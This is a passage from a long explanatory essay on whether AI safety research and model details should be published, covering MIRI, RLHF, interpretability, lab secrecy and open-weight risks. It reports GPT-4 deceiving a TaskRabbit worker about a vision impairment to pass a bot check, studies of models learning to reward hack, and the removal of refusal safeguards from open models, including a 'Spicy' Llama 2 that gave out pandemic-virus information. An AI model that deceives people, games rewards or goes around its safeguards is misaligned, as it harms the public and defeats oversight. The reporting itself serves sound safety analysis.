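MIRI responded by making most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. MIRI was looking for basic concepts that would let people describe precisely what an AI system is optimising for and how to aim it.

Fear of helping capabilities research was only part of MIRI's reason for not publishing. Nate Soares, its executive director, wrote that researchers tended to avoid ideas when they hadn't worked out whether the results would be safe to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing up half-formed ideas also took time, and Soares thought few outsiders benefited from them. He compared MIRI's work to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes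 on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. It would make it harder for MIRI to assess recruits, get criticism from outside scientists, and show donors what they were paying for. The longer MIRI waited to release a result, the more likely someone else was to waste time rediscovering it. MIRI still predicted that the policy would speed up its research overall.

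Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the secret project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and he did not mention secrecy as a possible cause. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the research.

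Ambitious research often fails, so this is weak evidence against secrecy. But outsiders could not look for any flaw in the theory or learn from the failure which approaches to avoid. Secrecy did not drive away MIRI's largest donor, Open Philanthropy, which gave it $4.38 million in 2020. By 2024 MIRI had shifted from mainly technical research to communications and policy, for which it needed an audience.

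### Training from human feedback

The best-known disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This training makes the model do more of what people want, which is both a goal of alignment research and a selling point.

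Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and later defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). He had meant it as a first step toward more ambitious plans that needed the same techniques, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they could not check alone. He also thought researchers would learn more about the method's failures by building it than by arguing about it. OpenAI published the first results in 2017, and a team under Geoffrey Irving completed its first project with language models in 2019. Some of Christiano's colleagues then began turning the method into a product.

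After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, critics asked whether this safety research had helped start a race. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a reply to Christiano that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as $10 billion of investment would have, partly by making Google and Microsoft compete, and he attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

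Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, the ease of access, and the public's surprise at how good language models had already become. He expected that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect, and that other people would have developed RLHF anyway. In a footnote, he made what he called a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had probably put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not the top ten. He guessed that it had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

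Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they had defined their terms. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of AI investment a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates cover the whole release, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller, and neither man could measure it.

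Within weeks, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot became notorious for hostile replies to users. Habryka relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and concluded that the alternatives could not produce a product fit to sell. If the guess was right, Bing's behavior is some evidence against Christiano's view that other training would have done nearly as well, though someone else might still have developed RLHF.

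Christiano also doubted that avoiding RLHF would have gained much useful time. He argued that people would have underestimated AI for longer, and that progress would have been more abrupt once they noticed. He expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers could study systems close to being dangerous, so he placed little value on an extra week in 2018. But he conceded that he had misjudged the timing. The follow-up research he had developed RLHF for needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so he could have worked on something else and let others take the first step. He thought critics had a stronger argument when they faulted safety researchers for helping to train large language models at all.

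### Interpretability and new architectures

In 2022, Anthropic's interpretability researchers described induction heads, small parts of a language model that look for an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If "Pérez" came after "Jorge" earlier in a story, an induction head will suggest "Pérez" the next time "Jorge" appears. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* says this mechanism accounts for a significant part of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

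That December, another group published a new language model design called H3 (Hungry Hungry Hippos) and cited the induction-heads paper as an inspiration. The paper on a successor, Hyena, did the same. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) reported that both groups had confirmed the induction-heads paper was a core motivation.

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023) explains how H3, a language model architecture, could process long texts with less computation. Most language models use attention, which compares every word in a text with the others, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length, n². H3 largely replaces attention with a state space model, which carries forward a running summary of the text and requires computation that grows as n log n. If a text grows from 1,000 words to 100,000, the computation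 rises 10,000-fold for attention and about 170-fold for the state space model. Earlier state space models had been poor at the kind of recall that induction heads perform. H3's designers used simple recall tasks to identify what was missing, then added it.

The citations show that the interpretability paper was useful to people designing new models, but not that H3 or Hyena depended on it or that these designs improved the strongest models. In the discussion of the case study, Chan said he knew of no advance inspired by interpretability that had contributed to a leading model. He argued that most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow, though attention is an exception. He added that H3 should not change anyone's mind much either way, because few new designs last, but one that did could matter a great deal.

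The answer changes if interpretability is defined more broadly. According to *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, researchers who studied attention found odd patterns, such as models directing a lot of attention to words that carry little meaning, and this work led to numerous fundamental improvements. The essay uses this point to defend interpretability, but the point also supports people who worry about publishing such research. However, much of the work was informal analysis by people trying to improve models, so a publication rule for safety researchers would not have stopped it.

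### Rules at Conjecture and Anthropic

Connor Leahy, who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019, went on to run Conjecture, a London company that worked on alignment. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covered only information that might speed up AGI, and excluded anything that was merely embarrassing. Conjecture gave each project one of three levels:

- Secret, for people on a written list.
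- Private, for particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation.
- Public, for everyone, with a reminder that nobody could take it back.

At Conjecture, any project that might conceivably improve AI capabilities started out secret. The company's examples of dangerous information included code that trains networks faster and its own interest in a published technique for doing so, since revealing that interest would draw attention to the technique. Leahy, as coordinator, had access to every secret. Anyone who deliberately leaked one, including senior managers, would lose their job. If an outsider asked, staff were to admit that they were following a secrecy policy and explain why.

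Conjecture used a calculation to justify keeping secrets from its own employees. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do is 0.99^30, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. These figures hold only if people act independently, an assumption also used in the unilateralist's curse.

The rules made secrecy much easier to start than to end. Anyone could ask to begin a project as secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. Publishing a private project required the agreement of every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders. One overcautious member could therefore keep a harmless result from the rest of the field.

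Beren, a former Conjecture researcher, described in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes* (2023) how he had favoured secrecy at first but turned against strict rules after seeing them in practice. Beren still thought that someone who found a way to train models 100 times faster should generally not share it. But he argued that most scientific progress comes from many people building on one another's work, and that a few trusted insiders could not replace them because they would be too busy deciding what to keep secret. Einstein was a patent clerk when he made his first great discoveries, and Beren doubted that Einstein could have made them if a few elite professors had kept theoretical physics to themselves.

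Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, decides whether to publish research mainly by its type. It generally does not publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up AI progress. It publishes much of its work on training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and on testing whether that training succeeds. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it to the public until the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed.

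Anthropic counts both RLHF and interpretability as safety research, so its categories do not settle which disputed work should be published. The induction-heads paper was safety research by this definition, but it still helped the designers of H3, a language model architecture.

### The 2023 debate

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote their post partly out of concern about H3. They thought publishing was good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment, but that this was often hard to predict. They suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities only because the tools were still poor, and that better tools would help both capabilities and alignment. They therefore proposed sharing research in steps, first in a private document with a few trusted people, then on an alignment forum, then as a public preprint, and finally at a conference. A new example of a known mechanism could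 be made public immediately, but a basic insight into how networks work should go first to the few trusted people.

The people who replied disagreed about how much difference publication makes. One commenter argued that far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so a useful paper speeds up interpretability by a larger proportion. The commenter also doubted that even Gwern, a writer whom some AI researchers cite as an influence, accounted for 0.1% of the variation in capabilities progress. Another replied that almost no individual does, but that a field-wide norm might change the speed of progress by something like 10%. Both points can be true, so a researcher deciding about one paper may reasonably ignore an effect that a conference or a large laboratory should consider when setting policy.

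Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, objected that the two kinds of progress can't be separated. He thought people would need to understand language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand before they could detect deception reliably, and that anyone who understood that much could probably build much stronger systems. He wanted organisations to agree on ways of sharing secrets before the need arose. Soares said that if he had "magic coordination powers", he would favour a large interpretability community whose members shared results freely with each other but with no one else.

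Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, thought the field was too young for this. He wanted many more people in it, including academics who were excited about capabilities, and he said that worrying about every indirect effect would paralyse them. He would ask only whether a paper directly helped capabilities researchers without improving anyone's understanding of models. He and Stephen Casper, who also studies interpretability, both thought that research too dangerous to publish was usually not worth doing.

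They also disagreed about **recruitment**. An academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that professors and students have to publish something, and that interpretability papers were better than the capabilities papers they would otherwise write. James Payor replied that capabilities researchers give the most prestige to work that helps them. He admired Anthropic's research on the inner workings of language models but thought it "pretty harmful to publish", and preferred invitation-only workshops. When someone asked how a closed circle would work across several organisations, he had no good answer, especially for people working alone.

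Hobbhahn and Chan also expected publication to improve the research itself, because authors take more care and readers find mistakes. A later example in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, by Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, supports them. Two papers reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model, and a third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made their results impossible to compare. If the first two teams had kept their work private, each might have kept trusting its own answer. But publication did not prevent the confusion, and Lan and colleagues call for shared guidelines and continuous review.

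### One decision worked through

Suppose a team finds a new way to trace how a model uses information from earlier in a long text. It can publish the method, share it with a trusted circle, or keep it. Assume that:

- Publication has a 20% chance of saving the alignment field ten days of work, an average gain of two days.
- There is a 10% chance that capabilities researchers could use the method to bring dangerous AI ten days closer, an average loss of one day.
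- A trusted circle would produce half the benefit, with a 25% chance of a leak to capabilities researchers.
- A day of alignment work saved makes up for a day of time lost.

Publishing then gains 2 − 1 = 1 day on average, and sharing with the circle gains 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The answer changes if the method is more useful for building models:

| Chance that the method helps capabilities | Publish | Share with a circle | Keep |
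|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 day | +0.75 days | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.5 days | 0 |
| 30% | −1 day | +0.25 days | 0 |

The circle is the better choice if the chance is above about 13%. Nobody can estimate such a probability closely enough to tell 10% from 15%, so two careful researchers could easily reach opposite decisions.

The chance that someone else will soon find the method makes little difference to whether to publish it. If there is a 60% chance that another team is about to publish it, every number in the table shrinks by 60% and the order of the choices stays the same. Rediscovery favours publishing only if capabilities researchers are more likely than alignment researchers to find the method on their own. That may be true of a trick that makes training cheaper, but is less likely for a tool that detects deception.

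Rare outcomes matter more. A 1% chance that the method leads to a breakthrough that brings dangerous AI a year closer adds 3.65 days to the expected loss from publishing, which is more than the whole expected benefit. An equal chance of saving a year of alignment work would cancel this out. Hobbhahn and Chan argued more generally that a few papers will account for most of the good and harm, so five harmless publications are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless.

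### When models read the research

Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that future models might learn from published work how people test them, and that developers might train models to pass the published tests without making them safer. They considered this danger much less important than the risk of helping capabilities research, but suggested keeping some tests in reserve. A related worry is that a model might behave badly because its training data contains so many descriptions of AI behaving badly, including alignment researchers' own warnings.

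Experiments have since given this worry some support. In *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on invented documents that discussed whether Claude tends to reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The documents contained no examples of reward hacking. Those claiming that Claude does it made models more likely to do it, while those claiming the opposite made them less likely. Further training of the kind companies normally use removed the most serious behaviour.

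In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test how documents about AI in the training data affect behavior. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of misaligned actions from 45% to 9% on their tests. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

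Both teams added large amounts of text written for the purpose, so their results don't show how much harm one more research paper would do. The results also suggest that developers could reduce the harm without secrecy, by leaving such papers out of the training data or adding more accounts of AI behaving well. Filters will miss some documents, as Hobbhahn and Chan warned, and researchers have to trust every developer to use them. Even so, these problems are less serious than hiding the research from the people who need it. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a test that works only if the model has not seen it.

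Laboratories have begun to publish more about the dangers of their own models. Anthropic releases each model with a system card that describes tests for dangerous abilities. It also plans to publish a broader risk report every three to six months under the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing catastrophic risks. Outsiders can use such reports to judge how dangerous a model is without learning how to build one.

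## Why did the leading labs stop explaining how their models were built?

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights for nine months in 2019 but published its method, which let two master's students copy the model. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 four years later, it withheld both the weights and the method. Google and Anthropic also became more guarded, partly for different reasons.

### GPT-3 as a service

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next text generator, GPT-3, only as a hosted service, which customers' software reached through an application programming interface (API). OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing the model:

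- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and expensive to run that few people outside big companies could have used the weights.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by changing who had access.

The second reason made sense for a small business, which could not have run GPT-3 itself, but it did not explain why OpenAI withheld the weights from universities and companies that could run it.

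Customers had to pass a review before launching an application. OpenAI asked who would use it and how risky and open-ended it was. The company considered applications that produced unlimited text from any prompt especially easy to misuse, and suggested safeguards such as human checks or limits on length and topic. It promised to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam or fake grassroots campaigns. Academics could apply to a separate programme, which drew tens of thousands of applicants and at first admitted very few. OpenAI gave priority to research on fairness and representation, and so chose which questions outsiders could study.

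OpenAI still explained how it had built GPT-3. The GPT-3 paper gave the number of parameters, 175 billion, and described the training text, much of which came from a public archive of web pages.

Hosting later proved useful against misuse. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI could not have done this if the hackers had held the weights. That is a good reason to keep weights private, but it has little to do with whether to publish a model's size or training method.

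### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page paper. One sentence in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists what the company chose not to disclose:

- the architecture, including the model's size
- the hardware
- the amount of computing used in training
- how it put together the training data
- the training method
- anything "similar"

OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons for withholding most details of how it built GPT-4. It disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the design behind most language models, trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh the reasons for secrecy against the scientific value of openness.

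A model's size and the amount of computing used to train it are valuable information for a rival. Language models improve predictably as developers add data, parameters and computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. OpenAI reported that it had predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing. It published a graph of this improvement but showed computing only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could see how regular the improvement was, but not how much a competitor would have to spend to match it.

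Outside researchers had to guess how the models were built. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) applied the scaling laws to its own estimate of GPT-4's size and concluded that such a model would need about 28 trillion tokens (pieces of words) of training text, 20 times the largest training set anyone had reported. Either OpenAI had found an enormous amount of new text or one of the paper's assumptions was wrong, and OpenAI's report did not include enough information to tell which.

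OpenAI wrote far more freely about the risks. In a long section on safety, it described the Alignment Research Center's tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In one test, the model claimed to have a vision impairment to persuade a worker on the odd-job website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating itself, but they did not have access to the final version and could not fine-tune the earlier versions they tested.

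This roughly matched OpenAI's prediction in its Charter that it would publish less in general but more on safety. But OpenAI also announced that GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored in around the bottom 10%. Bostrom would call that announcement an idea hazard, because it showed every competitor that such a model was possible and worth building.

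### OpenAI's competing reasons

Ilya Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the new policy in an interview that The Verge published the day after the launch. Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, quotes him as saying of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Sutskever argued that if AGI will be extremely powerful, it makes no sense to open-source it, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years. But he also said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

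Sutskever ranked the reasons the same way at Stanford University that April. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), an interviewer asked him whether OpenAI had closed its models for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. He replied that the models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the main reason. He said the field was in a "competitive phase" and that safety would become the main reason later. He said a model would be too dangerous to open-source if, for example, it could set up a biological laboratory by itself, from renting the space to hiring the technicians. He also acknowledged that open-source AI could prevent a few companies from controlling the technology.

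Sutskever's ranking of competition above safety is strong evidence of OpenAI's motives, because safety would have been the more flattering answer. His statement that "we were wrong" to be open is less reliable as an account of how OpenAI's thinking changed, because he had already told Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI need not share its science.

OpenAI also worried about making other companies hurry. It reported that this was one reason it had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It asked forecasters with good track records how different launch plans would affect the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI's concern may have been sincere, but it did not outweigh the benefits of launching, and the company did not wait the extra six months.

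Mollman suggests legal risk might also have played a part. Artists were already suing three companies over image generators trained on their work, and when The Verge asked Sutskever whether OpenAI's data was free of pirated material, he did not reply. His failure to reply is weak evidence, since someone in his position might well avoid the question whatever the answer. Fear of copyright suits would also explain only the secrecy about data, not about hardware or model size.

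### Google and DeepMind

Google's early restrictions on publishing came more from concern about embarrassment and legal trouble than about dangerous AI. In 2020, the year it asked Timnit Gebru to hold back a paper, Google added a review for research on "sensitive topics" to its existing check for trade secrets. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, quotes an internal warning that "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues. The sensitive topics included China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services.

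Google still published a good deal about how it built its largest models. When it announced the language model PaLM in April 2022, it withheld the weights but disclosed that the model had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, lists web pages, books, source code and social media conversations among the training text.

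Google's DeepMind faced a harder decision that year over its Chinchilla paper, which found that many leading models were inefficiently trained and explained how to get more ability from the same computing power. Demis Hassabis told TIME in January 2023 that DeepMind's internal ethics board had discussed whether publishing the paper would be unethical, because it might help less scrupulous firms release more powerful systems without safeguards. DeepMind published it, partly because "we weren't the only people to know", an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe had warned against.

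Hassabis said that DeepMind might soon have to stop publishing so freely. He complained of "freeloaders" who read other people's research without contributing any, and said they included nation states, which he would not name. The term could cover business rivals, hostile governments or careless developers, so it is unclear which of these worried him most.

Reports from 2025 point more clearly to competition. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the *Financial Times* that stricter vetting, meant to protect the company's lead, had made it harder to publish. Mora's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI so that OpenAI and others could not benefit from them. Google researchers had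 introduced the Transformer in 2017, and OpenAI had built the GPT models on it.

Some of the withheld research had no obvious value to a competitor. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back results showing Google's models performed worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Users would have wanted to know about both. All three articles rely on the same *Financial Times* report, so they do not confirm one another.

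Keeping papers secret is of limited use if the people who wrote them can leave. Anthropic's founders included the team that had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in 2024 the company's Claude 3 beat GPT-4 by some measures. DeepMind tried to slow such departures. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* describes contracts that kept some senior researchers, on full pay, from working for a rival for a year, a period one former employee called "forever in AI."

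### Anthropic's first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had about 50 employees and an unreleased chatbot, Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep Claude for internal safety testing. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, he knew that a release could make the company rich and famous, but he feared it would start a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

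Perrigo estimated that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". In a 2026 interview quoted by NDTV, Amodei said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI and that the world had probably "gained a few months".

Giving up a likely fortune is better evidence of a company's motives than announcing them. But the decision also shows how little one cautious company can achieve. The least hesitant developer set the date for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. Amodei compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting but both end up worse off.

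His restraint applied to one model at one moment. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front in capabilities without leading. The commenter doubted this would prevent a race and feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were already speeding each other up. A year later, Claude 3 was arguably the most capable model on the market.

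Anthropic is cautious about publishing capabilities research and also about demonstrating what its best models can do. OpenAI did not show the same caution with GPT-4's exam results. But keeping capabilities research private also protects Anthropic's products from competitors, so it is hard to tell whether safety or commercial interest matters more. The decision to withhold Claude was easier to interpret because it had an obvious commercial cost.

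### Which motive explains which secret

Fear of misuse gives labs a reason to withhold weights, because a fraudster can use a working model but not a count of the chips that trained it. Fear of a race gives them a reason to hide methods and impressive results, and copyright risk a reason to hide training data. Competition can explain all of these, as well as why a company would hide results that make its product look bad.

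| Motive | OpenAI | Google and DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Hosting let it cut off state-backed hackers | Possibly Hassabis's remark about nation states | Not part of Amodei's explanation |
| Racing | Six months of safety work, but no further delay | Ethics board discussed Chinchilla, then DeepMind published it | Withheld Claude at a high cost |
| Competition | Sutskever ranked it above safety | Scientists' accounts in 2025, noncompete contracts | Private research also protects its products |
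| Legal exposure | Lawsuits against similar companies | Named in the 2020 review policy | Not part of Amodei's explanation |

DeepMind's practice of delaying papers fits a competitive motive better than a safety one. A delay of a few months may give the company time to put a product on sale, but a method that would help a careless developer now will usually still help one when the paper appears. Someone who mainly feared a race between developers might still value those months.

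### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since October 2023, a group led from Stanford University has measured how much developers disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. The group's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, such as whether a company reveals the wages it pays people who prepare its data. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues scored ten developers in the first edition and repeated the exercise six months later.

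| Edition | Developers | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 or 41 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the latest edition's average score as 40, while the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives 41. Companies were especially secretive about their training data and training compute, both of which the GPT-4 report also left out.

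The fall of 17 or 18 points overstates how much companies changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges that this was the first edition to revise the indicators. The group made several of them stricter, added questions on topics such as how people use the models, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Scores also varied widely around the average. IBM scored 95, while the other twelve companies averaged about 36.

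Still, stricter questions alone are unlikely to explain why some companies' scores fell so much further than others'. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Both had become known partly for releasing open-weight models. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download their models too. Google, by contrast, had kept PaLM's weights private but disclosed the model's size and the makeup of its data.

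Withholding weights and withholding information are therefore separate choices, with different effects on outsiders. Someone with Alibaba's weights can run and alter the model without permission, but may not know whose writing it was trained on. Readers of Google's description of PaLM learned much more about how it was built, but could not run it. The Index combines many kinds of disclosure in one number, so a company with a low score may still disclose some of its methods. The score also does not separate secrets that might protect the public from those that cannot, such as the wages of data workers, which would not help anyone build a weapon.

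### A partial return to open weights

After GPT-3, OpenAI kept its leading language models closed but continued to release the weights of some other models, such as CLIP, an image model, and Whisper, which transcribes speech.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a powerful open-weight model. Fortune (2025) reported that Sam Altman admitted DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. Less than two years earlier, Sutskever had said OpenAI was wrong to have been so open.

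Altman's change of mind also made commercial sense. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune that value was moving from the models themselves to the systems that businesses build around them. An open-weight model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or the company's API.

That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, after testing how dangerous someone could make them by fine-tuning. It did not release the training data.

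Google also narrowed the gap between its open and closed models. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* reports that Gemma 4, an open-weight model, came from the same research and training infrastructure as the closed Gemini 3. Google was sharing more of its weights after DeepMind had reportedly tightened its rules on papers. OpenAI also released weights without explaining more about its models. Its score in the Transparency Index published four months after gpt-oss, under the stricter criteria, was 14 points lower than in 2024.

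## How much danger do open weights add?

Developers use training, filters and monitoring to try to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, but most of these safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. OpenAI therefore tested how dangerous fine-tuning could make gpt-oss.

When users download a model, the developer's filters and monitoring stay on its servers, and users can remove the model's trained refusals. Removing them used to take time and deep expertise, but WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that it has recently become far easier and more popular. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that safeguards barely hindered its 2026 tests of two leading Chinese open-weight models. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident.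 *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning made models less safe and standard tests often missed the change.

OpenAI could cut off state-backed hackers in 2024 because they were using its service, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see who is using it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues suggest in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that companies that host open models for others could monitor some of this use, but nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer.

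Nobody can recall published weights, so before release the developer also has to judge what people might do with the model using tools that don't exist yet.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta learned in 2023 how hard it is to share weights with only some people. On 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users kept sharing the files directly with each other.

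A developer that shares weights widely should expect them to leak, for the same reason that Conjecture kept secrets from its own staff. If 1,000 researchers each have a 99.9% chance of keeping the weights private, the chance that nobody leaks them is about 37%.

Within weeks, programmers had the smaller LLaMA models running on laptops, and a team at Stanford University had spent less than $600 training one to follow instructions. US legislators reacted with alarm (Brooks, 2025, *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*). Meta nevertheless became more open, and in July 2023 it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2, and use it commercially.

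Nobody has traced a catastrophe to the LLaMA leak. Less severe misuse, such as fraud, would be hard to trace to the model because Meta could not see what people did with it. *Beyond the Binary*, published in July 2025, acknowledged that there had not yet been widespread catastrophic misuse of any open-weight model, but warned against treating this as evidence of safety.

### Measuring marginal risk

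A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little danger if an encyclopedia explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to estimate marginal risk, as OpenAI had tried to do before releasing the full GPT-2. They proposed six steps and worked through two threats. One was the use of image generators to make fake sexual pictures of real people:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups make such pictures of public figures and of people they know.
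2. **Describe the existing risk.** People had long used Photoshop for this, and later face-swapping software. Users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** The software runs on ordinary devices, so it is hard to suppress. But social media companies can limit the spread of the pictures, and a nonprofit coordinates their removal.
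4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** Users can fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person, after which even someone with no skill can use it. Developers of closed models can block such requests. Reporters had documented several real cases involving open models.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend itself.** It is too late to stop the spread of general image generators, some of which run on a phone. Authorities and websites can still act against versions built for this purpose, and against the pictures.
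6. **State the uncertainties.** Abusers may move to small or encrypted platforms, and safer new models will not remove the old ones.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open image generators added considerable risk, but that open models added little to the danger from tools that search software for security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open ones. The second conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

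The framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits and any danger that nobody has thought of. The estimate of added danger also depends on what the developer compares the model with. In November 2026 the American company Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on biological, chemical and cyber threats as "Limited", meaning that Beam does not materially expand them relative to comparable open-weight models.

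Beam answered 48.5% of a set of difficult molecular biology questions correctly, while a score of 33% was enough to beat the median expert. All twelve other open-weight models that Reflection AI tested also beat 33%, and seven outscored Beam. Beam may therefore have added little danger, but a developer that judges releases by how much danger they add can always justify matching the most dangerous model that someone else has released. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness on a smaller scale.

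### Early studies of biological weapons

Much of the argument about open weights concerns biological weapons, because a single successful attack could kill millions of people. Researchers study "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) described a hackathon in which participants posed as attackers trying to learn how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, whose genome Kurzweil and Joy had wanted to keep out of public databases. The participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of Llama 2. Meta's version usually refused, while a version nicknamed "Spicy", which lacked those safeguards, gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would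 spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were.

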